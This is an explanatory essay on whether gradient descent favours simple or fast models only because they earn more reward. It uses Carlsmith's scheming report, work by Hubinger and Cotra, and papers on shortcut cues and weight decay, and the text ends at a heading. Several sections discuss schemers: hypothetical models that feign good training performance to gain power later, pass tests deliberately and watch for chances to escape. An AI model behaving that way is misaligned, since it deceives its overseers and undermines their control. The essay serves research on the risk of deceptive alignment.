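# Does gradient descent favour simple models only because they earn more reward?

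## What is gradient descent choosing between, and what do "simple" and "fast" mean?

Developers train almost all modern neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from a network with random internal settings and changes them slightly at each step, using a small sample of data to work out which changes would improve the network's score. People who try to predict what trained networks will be like, especially those worried about AI systems with hidden goals, often claim that SGD "selects for" simplicity or speed. This claim can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

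Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a simple example in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, crediting it to fellow researcher Ajeya Cotra. A classifier is trained on pictures of two kinds of shape, where every shape of the first form is blue and every shape of the second form is red. The network can get every training picture right by going by either colour or form, so its training score doesn't show which rule it has learned. The rules disagree only when someone swaps the colours, and then, according to Hubinger, the network "always" turns out to have learned colour. Cotra's version, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), uses invented red objects called thneebs. She is more guarded, writing that a network would "likely" go by colour and that "we don't really know why".

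When several cues predict the label equally well, a network can strongly favour one of them, but it doesn't always. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network, from ten random starts each, on drawings of simple shapes with three labels. Colour, form, size and orientation all coincided perfectly with the label. When the networks were tested on drawings in which the cues no longer coincided, all three types favoured colour. Two scored at chance, 33.3%, on every other cue, while the third (ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network) also picked up some size, form and orientation. On photographs of faces, the networks leaned towards ethnicity over gender and age, but no cue dominated. Research on whether image networks rely on texture or shape adds a caution about measuring such preferences. According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture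 Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), the training data and the way developers augment it can change the measured preference substantially, and a network whose answers follow texture may still encode shape internally. A test with swapped cues therefore shows only which cue the network's answers follow when the cues conflict.

### One step of training

A network's parameters are the numbers that fix how it turns an input into an output; call the whole list $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In reinforcement learning a reward takes its place, and higher is better. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a route to power, uses "reward" for any such feedback signal, so that low loss counts as high reward. One step of SGD is

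$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of examples drawn for step $t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on that batch would rise if the parameter rose slightly. The step moves every parameter the other way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ keeps small. (With a reward, the minus sign becomes a plus.) Nothing in the formula mentions simplicity or speed. If they influence the result, they do so through $L$ or through something around the formula: the starting parameters, the architecture, the size of the steps, the noise in the batches.

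In a toy version of the coloured shapes, let colour $c$, form $s$ and the correct label $y$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier output $w_c c + w_s s$, where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are its only parameters. In training, $c$, $s$ and $y$ always agree, so the squared error on every picture is $(w_c + w_s - 1)^2$. Any pair $(w_c, w_s)$ that adds up to 1 has zero loss. The pair $(1, 0)$ is a pure colour rule, $(0, 1)$ is a pure form rule, and there are infinitely many mixtures.

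The random start, not the data, determines which of them SGD reaches. The gradient is the same for both parameters, so each step adds the same amount to both and the difference $w_c - w_s$ never changes. With a start at $(0.4, -0.2)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to $(0.56, -0.04)$ and training ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$. On a picture with the colours swapped, this classifier follows colour, because 0.8 is larger than 0.2.

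Large networks have the same freedom on an enormous scale, because they have so many parameters that a great many combined changes leave the training loss where it was. Some of this freedom is idle: exchange two internal units along with all their connections, and the network computes exactly the same function as before. The interesting freedom is between functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Scimeca and colleagues write it in terms of sets. Let $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ contain every parameter setting with zero loss on the training pictures, where the cues coincide (in practice, loss below a small threshold). Let $\Theta_{\text{colour}}$ contain those with zero loss when all possible pictures carry labels by colour, and $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ the same for form. Then

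$$\Theta_{\text{colour}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}} \cap \Theta_{\text{shape}} = \emptyset$$

The last part holds because one function cannot label a picture by both its colour and its shape when the two require different labels.

An *inductive bias* is anything, apart from the observed data, that makes a learning process prefer one solution over another. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia and colleagues, 2018) defines the term in roughly this way. The sources it lists include the architecture, the optimisation algorithm, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). The toy classifier can also acquire a preference for colour from the way its input is encoded. If colour is coded as $\pm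 2$ instead of $\pm 1$ and both parameters start at zero, training ends with colour contributing 0.8 of the output and form 0.2.

Every learner that generalises has some inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, infer this from the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm does better than others across all possible problems. SGD therefore has preferences beyond the data. People disagree about whether simplicity and speed are among them and, in Carlsmith's terms, whether these properties count only through the reward they bring or as extra criteria alongside it.

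### What "selects" leaves out

The word "selects" suggests choosing from a set of existing candidates. Cotra's essay uses an analogy of this kind, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, choosing from a pool of applicants based on a work trial. The hiring process stands for training, which "implicitly searches" a large space of possible models and picks out one that performs well.

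The word "implicitly" matters there, because SGD never compares two finished models. At any moment there is one list of parameters, and the next step depends on the slope of the loss at that point. (Cotra describes the procedure this way herself a few paragraphs later.) A model with a better score, or a simpler one with the same score, may exist in parameter space but have no effect on training if no series of small steps leads to it. Carlsmith takes this seriously as an objection to some stories about hidden goals. Even if a model with a certain goal would earn more reward, SGD would have to reach it through tiny changes that each increase reward. He does not think the objection is decisive, because similar intuitions once led people to think that eyes could not evolve.

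"Selects" is still a usable shorthand for "tends to end up with", as long as readers don't take it to mean that gradient descent compares candidates. How far the final model depends on the path training takes is a separate matter, which researchers call path dependence. Some authors define selection more exactly. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris say that a pattern of thinking inside a model is "selected" to the degree that the actions it would choose cause it to have influence when the model goes into use. On that definition selection works through behaviour, so two patterns that always choose the same actions are selected equally strongly, however simple or complicated they are.

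### Three meanings of "simple"

One way to measure the simplicity of a network's algorithm is by how long the program would be if you wrote it as ordinary code. Carlsmith calls this *re-writing simplicity*. The colour rule takes only a line or two of Python to average the red values in the picture, average the blue values, and compare the two. A rule for telling triangles from squares takes a good deal more code, because it has to find an outline and count its corners.

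That comparison depends on Python, though. In a language with a built-in command for counting corners and no convenient way to read off colour values, the form rule might well be the shorter. Theorists have a standard reply. Write $K_A(f)$ for the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ in language $A$, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$,

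$$K_A(f) \le K_B(f) + k_{AB}$$

where $k_{AB}$ is the length of a program in $A$ that can run programs written in $B$. This constant is the same for every $f$, so for very complex functions it hardly matters. For a comparison between two particular algorithms it can matter a great deal. If the constant is 10,000 bits and the algorithms differ by 50 bits in one language, the inequality leaves room for the opposite order in the other. Carlsmith writes that it is not clear to him when such constants matter to an analysis and when they do not. He suspects that some discussions quietly assume what he calls "simplicity realism", the view that there is an objective simplicity which all the measures track imperfectly. He grants that different measures often agree, but would rather not rest an argument on it.

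Carlsmith himself prefers *parameter simplicity*, which is how few of the network's own parameters it takes to encode the algorithm. This needs no imaginary translation, and a real network has a limited supply of parameters. In the coloured-shapes example, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with under 1% error on the training set. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and form 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The full-sized ResNet20 favoured the cues in the same order. These figures don't directly measure what Carlsmith has in mind, since the smallest network able to learn a rule may use fewer parameters than a large network devotes to that rule, and he leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity properly. Scimeca and colleagues offer the counts as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It is reasonable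 to expect short code and few parameters to go together, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

People also call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it was probable to begin with. Carlsmith's example is a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so one bit of evidence (one halving of the possibilities) is enough to establish it. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" starts out much less likely and needs more bits. Calling the first hypothesis simpler in this sense only means that it was more probable in advance, and Carlsmith calls this usage *trivial simplicity*. Occam's razor, by contrast, is the claim that hypotheses that score well on some independent measure of simplicity are more often true, and that claim could be false. Under the trivial usage, "SGD favours simple models"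 could never be false, because a model would count as simple just by being a likely outcome.

Arguments in this area easily switch between these meanings. Hubinger's talk introduces simplicity as how hard it is to specify an algorithm in the network's weights, explains this as the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down, and a little later describes it as how carefully one has to "aim" to hit the right spot in the space of all models. The first is close to parameter simplicity, and the second is re-writing simplicity. The third is close to prior probability, and Hubinger estimates it by counting the models of each kind.

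### Two meanings of "fast"

Hubinger measures an algorithm's speed by how much computation it needs each time the trained model produces an output. This *run-time speed* can conflict with simplicity. For example, a short program can test whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor, but it runs more slowly than a longer program that looks the number up in a stored table. A network stores information in its parameters and works things out in its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. An algorithm that works something out for each input instead of storing it can therefore use fewer parameters but more computation.

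The architecture of an ordinary feedforward network fixes the amount of arithmetic it does per input, so a slow algorithm uses up more of that fixed amount rather than making the network take longer. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence per input. If extra reasoning takes ten of those steps before useful work can begin, it uses about 0.1% of the maximum.

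*Speed of learning* is how few training steps SGD needs to reach a solution. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) gave networks a low-level cue and a high-level one (symbols) that predicted the label equally well, and the networks relied on the low-level cue. When trained on each cue separately, they learned every other cue in fewer than 100 passes through the data but needed far more to learn the symbols. The paper's tentative explanation is that training settles into whichever good solution it can reach in fewer steps. Run-time speed is not a factor, since a network of a given size does the same arithmetic on every picture whichever cue it has learned. Cotra's remark that colour is "easier" for SGD to find is also about speed of learning, as is her suggestion that once the network recognises redness perfectly there is little incentive to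 "keep looking".

### The models in dispute

The debate about simplicity and speed is mostly a debate about goals. It assumes, as Carlsmith does explicitly, that future models will be well described as making plans in pursuit of objectives, and it asks which objectives training will leave them with. Three types of model come up constantly:

- A *training saint* pursues the very thing that training rewards, such as collecting gold coins if the reward is for gold coins.
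- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* understands how its training works and wants a high score for its own sake, within the episode (the span of time over which training pushes the model to care about consequences).
- A *schemer* also understands its training and aims for a high score, but as a means to gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems, in the service of some further goal.

Carlsmith adds models that pursue something that happened to correlate with reward, without considering the training process. Redwood Research's more recent *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) classifies models slightly differently. It broadens the reward-seeker into a "fitness-seeker", which may aim at reward or directly at having influence once the model is in use. It keeps the schemer and adds "kludges", bundles of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

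All of these can behave identically in training, which is why Hubinger uses coloured shapes as an example in a talk on deception. The comparison is imperfect because swapping the colours shows what a shape classifier has learned, whereas a schemer that recognises a test has a reason to pass it.

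## What are the two readings, and what would tell them apart?

If schemers, training saints and reward seekers can all score well in training, anyone who thinks SGD will favour one of them for being simpler has to explain how simplicity affects the outcome. Carlsmith distinguishes two explanations. On the *contributors-to-reward* reading, SGD selects only for high reward. Simplicity and speed can help predict which model training produces, but only because they help predict how much reward a model earns. On the *extra-criteria* reading, SGD also selects for simplicity (or speed, or some other property), even where that property makes no difference to reward.

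He illustrates the difference with two versions of one argument for expecting schemers. Both assume that a schemer can have a simpler goal than a training saint. The saint has only one possible goal, which could be complicated, but a great many goals would give a model some reason to seek power later, so SGD can settle on one of the simplest. In the contributors-to-reward version, the schemer stores its goal in fewer parameters and can use the parameters it saves to do its tasks better, so it earns more reward. In the extra-criteria version, both models earn high reward, but SGD also favours simpler goals, so we should expect the schemer.

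Both readings reach the same conclusion, but different facts would undermine each. The contributors-to-reward version is weak if the network has parameters to spare, because saving a few on the goal then adds little reward. Spare parameters don't weaken the extra-criteria version, but it fails if SGD has no preference for simple goals at equal reward. The argument from speed also has these two versions, but it counts against schemers, which have to work out why a high score serves their long-term plans and watch for chances to escape. That extra reasoning might lower their reward, or SGD might disfavour long computations even when they don't reduce reward.

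*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar division. It predicts a model's motives from how strongly training reinforces them because of the behaviour they produce, and from an "implicit prior" that covers every other influence. It includes both simplicity and speed in this prior, but its argument for simplicity is that a general motive can produce well-rewarded behaviour in all contexts with fewer parameters. That leaves open whether using fewer parameters matters because it earns reward or because SGD favours it anyway.

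### What depends on the difference

Carlsmith says the difference between the readings may not matter in the end, but he thinks it is worth keeping track of which one an argument uses. The contributors-to-reward reading relies only on reward, which we know SGD selects for. It also makes simplicity and speed comparable, because it measures both by their effect on reward. On this reading, SGD selects against a schemer if its extra reasoning reduces reward by more than its simpler goal increases it, unless the result is changed by noise in training or by slack (the amount by which a model can fall short of the best reward without training correcting it).

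The extra-criteria reading leaves more questions to answer, because someone who adopts it has to say which properties SGD favours and how much weight each one gets. Answering them requires the research on inductive biases. Someone who adopts this reading may even accept that training sometimes produces a model with a worse score, as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory that fits the data less well. The reading also suggests that developers might change the biases on purpose. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that deceptive programs have to spend computation planning their deception, so a training process that favours programs using less computation may help to keep them out.

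Carlsmith leans towards looking at reward first, and he explains why with an analogy. Imagine that someone is buying a house and that we know they are searching very hard for the cheapest one. They also have some other criteria, which we understand poorly and which may only break ties or may count for more than that. To predict which house they bought, should we study the prices or the hazy criteria? His current answer is the prices. (He is replying to Hubinger, who regards the two readings as two views of the same question.)

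The analogy is persuasive as long as the houses differ in price, but arguments about schemers usually start from kinds of model that would all earn high reward. If ten houses share the lowest price, knowing the prices only narrows the choice to those ten. Which of them is chosen can still matter a great deal, because *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. A defender of the analogy could reply that exact ties are rare and that a hard enough search will find the house that costs a pound less, but whether SGD searches that hard is an empirical question.

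Carlsmith also remarks that the contributors-to-reward reading may be best understood as setting aside the question of inductive biases. This suggests two versions of it. In the strong version, simplicity influences training only through reward, so once you know how much reward two models earn, knowing which is simpler doesn't help you predict which one training will produce. The modest version is advice to compare rewards, since SGD certainly responds to them, and it makes no claim about models that earn equal reward. If an experiment showed that SGD prefers simple models at equal reward, the strong version would be wrong, but the modest version would only be incomplete.

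### Biases as a tiebreaker

Hubinger took a position between the two readings in an online discussion of double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows or trains for longer. The error peaks when the network can only just fit its training data. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* (2019) offers the intuition that effectively only one model fits the data at this point. In a larger network many models fit, and the paper says that SGD's implicit bias leads it to good ones for reasons nobody yet understood.

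Hubinger gave a similar account, in which further training makes more models reachable, including more with zero training error, and so gives the inductive biases a larger set to act on. He wrote that developers train exclusively on the loss and in effect use the inductive biases only as a tiebreaker. In Bayesian terms, he thought machine learning gives too much weight to how well a model fits the data and too little to how probable it was beforehand.

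Another participant objected that the loss usually includes a penalty on large parameters as well as a measure of fit to the data. This penalty applies throughout training and to networks of every size, whether or not any models are tied. Some of the double-descent experiments ran without such a penalty, so the bias might come from elsewhere. If it does, Hubinger would still have to explain how training produces a bias that breaks ties but has no effect before there are any.

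The same participant suggested a partial answer. A penalty can reshape a network without raising the training error only if the error stays flat along some direction in parameter space. Each training example removes one such direction, so a network with about as many parameters as examples has none left, while a much larger network has many. A pressure that acts all the time could therefore look like a tiebreaker, because it would show its full effect only when the data left some directions flat. The participant admitted that this explains the effect of network size better than the effect of longer training.

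### Three models

A small example shows where the positions disagree. Suppose that training could end with any of three models:

- A is simple and earns a reward of 0.90.
- B is complex and earns 0.91.
- C is simple and earns 0.91.

One model "wins" against another here if training ends with it more often over many runs. To put the extra-criteria reading into numbers, let $R(m)$ be the reward of model $m$, let $S(m)$ be 1 if the model is simple and 0 if it is complex, and suppose that SGD favours whichever model has the higher value of

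$$R(m) + \alpha S(m)$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of reward that simplicity is worth. A then has a value of $0.90 + \alpha$ against 0.91 for B, so A wins if $\alpha$ is larger than 0.01. C beats B for any $\alpha$ above zero.

| Position | A (simple, 0.90) or B (complex, 0.91)? | B (complex, 0.91) or C (simple, 0.91)? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to reward | B | No answer |
| Tiebreaker | B | C |
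| Extra criteria, $\alpha$ below 0.01 | B | C |
| Extra criteria, $\alpha$ above 0.01 | A | C |

The contributors-to-reward reading doesn't predict whether gradient descent will favour B or C, because they earn the same reward. Its strong version does predict that any preference between them has nothing to do with simplicity. Simplicity can still matter on this reading by helping a model earn reward. Perhaps C reaches 0.91 only because its short goal left parameters free for other work, but then the 0.91 already includes that benefit, and giving C a further bonus for the same saved parameters would count them twice.

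If B and C differed only in simplicity and training usually ended with C, the strong contributors-to-reward reading would be wrong. But that result wouldn't show whether simplicity is a tiebreaker or an extra criterion, and a very small $\alpha$ behaves just like a tiebreaker. Telling them apart requires a case such as A against B, where one is simpler and the other earns more reward.

Even that case is harder to interpret if training is too imprecise for the difference between 0.90 and 0.91 to matter. A and B are then effectively tied, so a preference for simplicity that only breaks ties would also favour A. An experimenter has to know how small a difference in reward can affect training before drawing conclusions from a win for A.

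### Where a preference can enter

A preference for simple or fast models can enter training through the reward, through penalties that developers add to the objective, through the update rule, or through the starting point.

A length penalty is the easiest case to classify: if developers deduct points for long answers, a model that reasons briefly earns more reward. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked whether slowness matters only when it lowers reward, as the reader expected. The reply agreed about length penalties but said that some forms of speed preference don't depend on reward. Its two examples were the limit that a network's depth puts on sequential steps, and details of how SGD works that might favour shorter chains of computation.

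Of those two examples, the depth limit is part of the starting point, if that includes the architecture as well as the initial parameters. It rules out some algorithms before training begins, but it doesn't favour the shorter of two algorithms that both fit. The initial parameters can favour simplicity more subtly, if random settings are more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. Carlsmith mentions evidence for this but hasn't examined it closely. He says such a bias would make simplicity relevant as an extra criterion, because it would exist before SGD began to optimise for reward.

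The behavioural selection post suggests that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting certain flaws in their reward, even though doing so would have earned more, because they never tried those behaviours. They therefore stay closer to the model they started from, a language model that had already learned to imitate text. Here the starting point can keep training from reaching a higher reward, though for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

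A preference in the update rule would come from the size of SGD's steps, the noise in its batches, or any adjustment the rule makes to the gradient. If these make some solutions easier to reach or stay in than others that earn equal reward, that too counts as an extra criterion.

Penalties are harder to place. The usual weight penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, so that the objective becomes

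$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with $\lambda$ setting its strength. The penalty is in the training objective, since the optimiser is told to reduce it. But it isn't in the reward, if reward means a score for behaviour, because two networks that give the same output on every input can have parameters of very different sizes. Carlsmith's loose use of "reward" for any feedback signal doesn't settle the matter: the penalty certainly contributes to the gradient, but it is odd to call it feedback when it takes no account of what the model did.

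Nor does it help to ask where the penalty appears in the code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, set out the standard derivation. One step of SGD on the penalised objective is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\nabla L(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t\right) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The middle expression is ordinary SGD on an objective with a penalty. The right-hand expression is SGD on the original loss, with an update rule that first shrinks every parameter by a small fraction. The two are equal, so with plain SGD a weight penalty can be described equally well as part of the objective or part of the update rule.

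Without such a penalty, the toy classifier from the coloured-shapes example stopped at $(0.8, 0.2)$ with zero loss. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the objective has a single lowest point, at about $(0.476, 0.476)$. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of an even mixture of colour and form, but it also reduces accuracy slightly, because the two parameters now add up to 0.952 instead of 1, which leaves a loss of about 0.002. This supports the objection to Hubinger, because an ordinary weight penalty does more than break ties. The penalty also favours something different from parameter simplicity. It selects the mixture, which uses both parameters, over a pure colour rule, which needs only one, because two medium-sized parameters have a smaller sum of squares than one large one.

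With other optimisers the two descriptions are no longer equivalent. AdamW, a common choice for large models, rescales the step for each parameter and applies the shrinkage separately. Analysis suggests that it acts as if minimising the loss while keeping every parameter below a fixed size, though Chen and colleagues note that nobody has shown that it converges to such a solution. They propose a variant that shrinks a parameter only when the optimiser's own step isn't pushing it away from zero. In their analysis, this variant still reaches points where the gradient of the original loss is zero, then moves among them towards smaller parameters until it can't shrink any parameter without enlarging another.

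That makes the variant a tiebreaker by design, and a limited one. A toy classifier at $(1.3, -0.3)$ would slide to $(1, 0)$, the pure colour rule, with its loss at zero throughout. One at $(0.8, 0.2)$ would stay there, because it could shrink one parameter only by enlarging the other. In tests on language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters, the variant generally ended with a lower validation loss (the loss on held-out text) than standard weight decay. This fits the idea that the standard method gives up some accuracy for smaller parameters, but the variant also sped up training, which could account for some of the gain.

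It makes most sense to count a weight penalty as an extra criterion, because it can favour one of two models that behave identically. A critic could accept the same facts about training but define reward as everything in the objective, which would put the penalty under the contributors-to-reward reading instead. In the example of the three models, a penalty of 0.02 on complexity would leave B with 0.89 on the objective and 0.91 in reward. If training then ended with A, the result would be the better model by the objective but the worse one by reward. So showing that SGD "only" maximises its objective doesn't show that simplicity matters only through reward.

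### Holding reward fixed

The decisive test has two halves. In the first, the experimenter holds reward fixed and varies simplicity. She sets up a simple and a complex solution that earn the same reward, trains many networks from different random starts, and counts how often each solution appears. If simplicity matters only through reward, the counts shouldn't depend on which solution is simpler. In the second half, she holds simplicity fixed and varies reward, as in a comparison of A with C. All the positions predict that C will win, so this half can't decide between them. It measures how strongly training responds to a difference in reward, which shows whether 0.01 is large enough to matter or lies within the slack.

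With both measurements, the experimenter can raise the complex solution's reward advantage until training produces that solution as often as the simple one. The advantage at that point is an estimate of $\alpha$. An estimate of zero would favour the strong contributors-to-reward reading, while one no larger than the slack would fit with simplicity acting as a tiebreaker.

It is hard to change a solution's simplicity without also changing its reward. Carlsmith's preferred explanation of why simplicity matters is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters that the model can use to earn more reward. If that is right, simpler solutions will usually get higher reward, so counting which solutions SGD finds can't show whether it responded to simplicity or to reward. An experimenter could use a network with far more parameters than the task needs, so that freeing some doesn't increase reward. But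 a larger network also has a different starting point, and its built-in biases may differ too.

Equal reward at the end of training isn't enough to tell the two readings apart either. Carlsmith reports a suggestion from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that parameters and computing steps may be scarcer early in training, when the network has formed fewer useful structures. A complicated goal would then reduce reward more at the beginning than at the end. Two solutions could both finish with a reward of 0.91 even though the simple one earned more for the first half of the run. Because SGD follows the slope at each step, it might have settled on the simple solution by then. Judging by the final scores alone, SGD would seem to use an extra criterion, even though reward had determined the result.

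The experiment with coloured shapes doesn't settle which reading is right. Scimeca and colleagues in effect held the final reward fixed while simplicity varied, and the networks favoured colour, the simplest cue by parameter count. But colour may also have reduced the loss faster in the first few passes through the data, in which case the networks could have preferred it because of reward. To rule that out, an experiment would have to match the two solutions on how quickly each one increases the reward, as well as on the final reward.

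## How could simplicity or low computing cost raise reward?

If simplicity affects training only through reward, a simpler algorithm must help a model score better. The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm needs fewer parameters, which leaves more for other work. Likewise, a model that uses fewer computational steps on one thing can use more on its task.

The value of a saving depends on how badly the rest of the network needs the room. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analyse this for networks that have to represent more features (separate properties of the input) than they have dimensions to put them in. Let $C_i$, between 0 and 1, be the share of a dimension that feature $i$ gets, and let $D$ be the number of dimensions. Training then solves

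$$\min L(C_1, \dots, C_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i C_i \le D$$

At the best allocation, every partly represented feature has the same marginal value,

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = p$$

where $p$ is in effect the price of capacity, or how fast the loss would fall if the network had slightly more room. The most important features get a whole dimension each, and features whose marginal value never reaches $p$ get nothing.

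For six equally important features that are mostly near zero and occasionally large (with a kurtosis of 9), the formulas in their toy model give a lowest possible loss of 9.6 with three neurons, 5.3 with four, 2.3 with five and zero with six. Freeing one more neuron from an unrelated job therefore reduces the loss by 4.3 if the features had three neurons before, by 2.3 if they had five, and by nothing if they already had six. The capacity mechanism works only while $p$ is above zero.

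### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith estimates how much capacity a simpler goal could save. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average cost of a concept is then at most

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

parameters. A rival goal that took only one parameter would save 999,999 of them, or about 0.0001% of the network.

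Carlsmith thinks the saving is much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to pass as honest. The network stores the concept whatever its goal is, so the goal only has to point to it. He imagines a database of $2^{50}$ concepts, in which "pleasure" might be at location 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of "wabi-sabi" at location 125,355. A 50-bit address can pick out any entry. At one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the network.

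By contrast, the extra reasoning takes ten of the 10,000 steps in Carlsmith's imagined network, or 0.1%. That is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, even on the million-parameter estimate. Carlsmith finds it strange to expect the saved parameters to matter more than the extra steps, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

His parameter figures look high compared with measurements of how much models can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Random data contains no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by remembering it. The amount remembered levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a million parameters hold 450 kilobytes, about as much plain text as a short novel, which seems more than the concept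 of honesty would need. A 50-bit pointer would need 14 parameters.

The rate varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to its own small networks and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, which would raise the cost of the pointer to 64 parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of 2 bits per parameter, or 1 bit if the model sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Their own experiments suggest that such figures can underestimate capacity. With long training and careful tuning, the width that a one-layer network needed to memorise a set of facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, up to about 50,000. (The table that stores a vector for each entity still grew with the number of entities.)

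None of this undermines the conclusion that a pointer takes little capacity. But these experiments measure how well networks store facts and random strings, whereas Carlsmith's argument depends on how much capacity it takes to make a stored concept work as a goal, which he calls even more uncertain territory.

### Which assumptions matter

The number of concepts hardly matters, because the length of a pointer to one of them grows only with the logarithm of that number. A trillion-parameter network could not store $2^{50}$ concepts separately, since each would get about a thousandth of a parameter, but reducing the number to a million only shortens the pointer from 50 bits to 20.

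The assumptions about reasoning matter far more. The 0.1% figure holds only if the network works out afresh on every input that a high score serves its plans, and does nothing useful until it has finished. Carlsmith acknowledges that a network might do this reasoning alongside its task, or remember the conclusion. Storing "do well in training" in the network's parameters might take up about as much room as a simpler pointer saves, so the two effects would roughly cancel. Other conclusions, such as whether now is a good time to escape, are harder to store because they change with the situation.

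The parameter estimate also assumes that the models differ only in their goals. Carlsmith points out that the extra reasoning may need parameters of its own. If it needed more than 50, the schemer would be more complex overall, despite its simpler goal.

Even if both percentages are right, they are shares of different resources, and on the contributors-to-reward reading they can be compared only by their effect on the score. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, provide a rough exchange rate. Using about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models, they fitted the loss as

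$$L = \frac{c_m}{m^{0.98}} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell^{1.2}} + \frac{c_T}{T^{0.30}} + L_0$$

where $m$ is the width of the network, $\ell$ the number of layers, $T$ the amount of training data and $L_0$ the loss that no model can avoid.

Ten steps out of 10,000 correspond to one layer out of 1,000, and losing one layer increases the depth term by about 0.12%. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so losing 0.0001% of the parameters means losing 0.00005% of the width. This increases the width term by about 0.00005%. The extra reasoning would therefore hurt performance more unless the width term were some 2,400 times as large as the depth term. This supports Carlsmith's ordering, although a network of 1,000 layers is far deeper than any model used in the fit.

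The calculation may overstate the loss by treating each step of other reasoning as a layer lost. Liu and colleagues found that most layers in language models do similar work and reduce error by averaging, which they call inefficient. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that models under-use their depth, whatever their size, their training or the demands of the task. If some layers contribute little, a network might be able to fit in ten extra steps with almost no loss to its other work.

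### Does a large network have room to spare?

The same objection applies to parameters. If a network has more of them than it can use, $p$ is zero and saving some does not raise reward. The results of Basareh and colleagues give this some support, since they suggest that language models could hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates implied.

However, language models train on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of its training text. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give further evidence that models are short of capacity. Language models represent many more features than they have dimensions,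 so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In their toy model, the loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions (the width), and they found that four families of openly available models matched this prediction. A wider network would still do better, so capacity used for one purpose is capacity that could have lowered the loss elsewhere.

Even if freeing capacity lowers the loss, a tiny saving lowers it very little. In the fit to the Chinchilla models, having 0.0001% more parameters lowers one part of the loss by 0.00005%. Capacity may also be scarce while a model learns to predict text in general and plentiful when developers later train it on a narrow task.

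One reply, suggested by Christiano, is that resources are scarcer early in training. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, sometimes imagines SGD as having a limited budget of "work", so that an easy change to the goal leaves more for improving the rest of the model. This picture is loose, because each step of SGD changes all the parameters at once and the formula contains no such budget. It does reflect the fact that training runs end, so a change that delays other improvements is a disadvantage even when the network has spare capacity.

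### Slack

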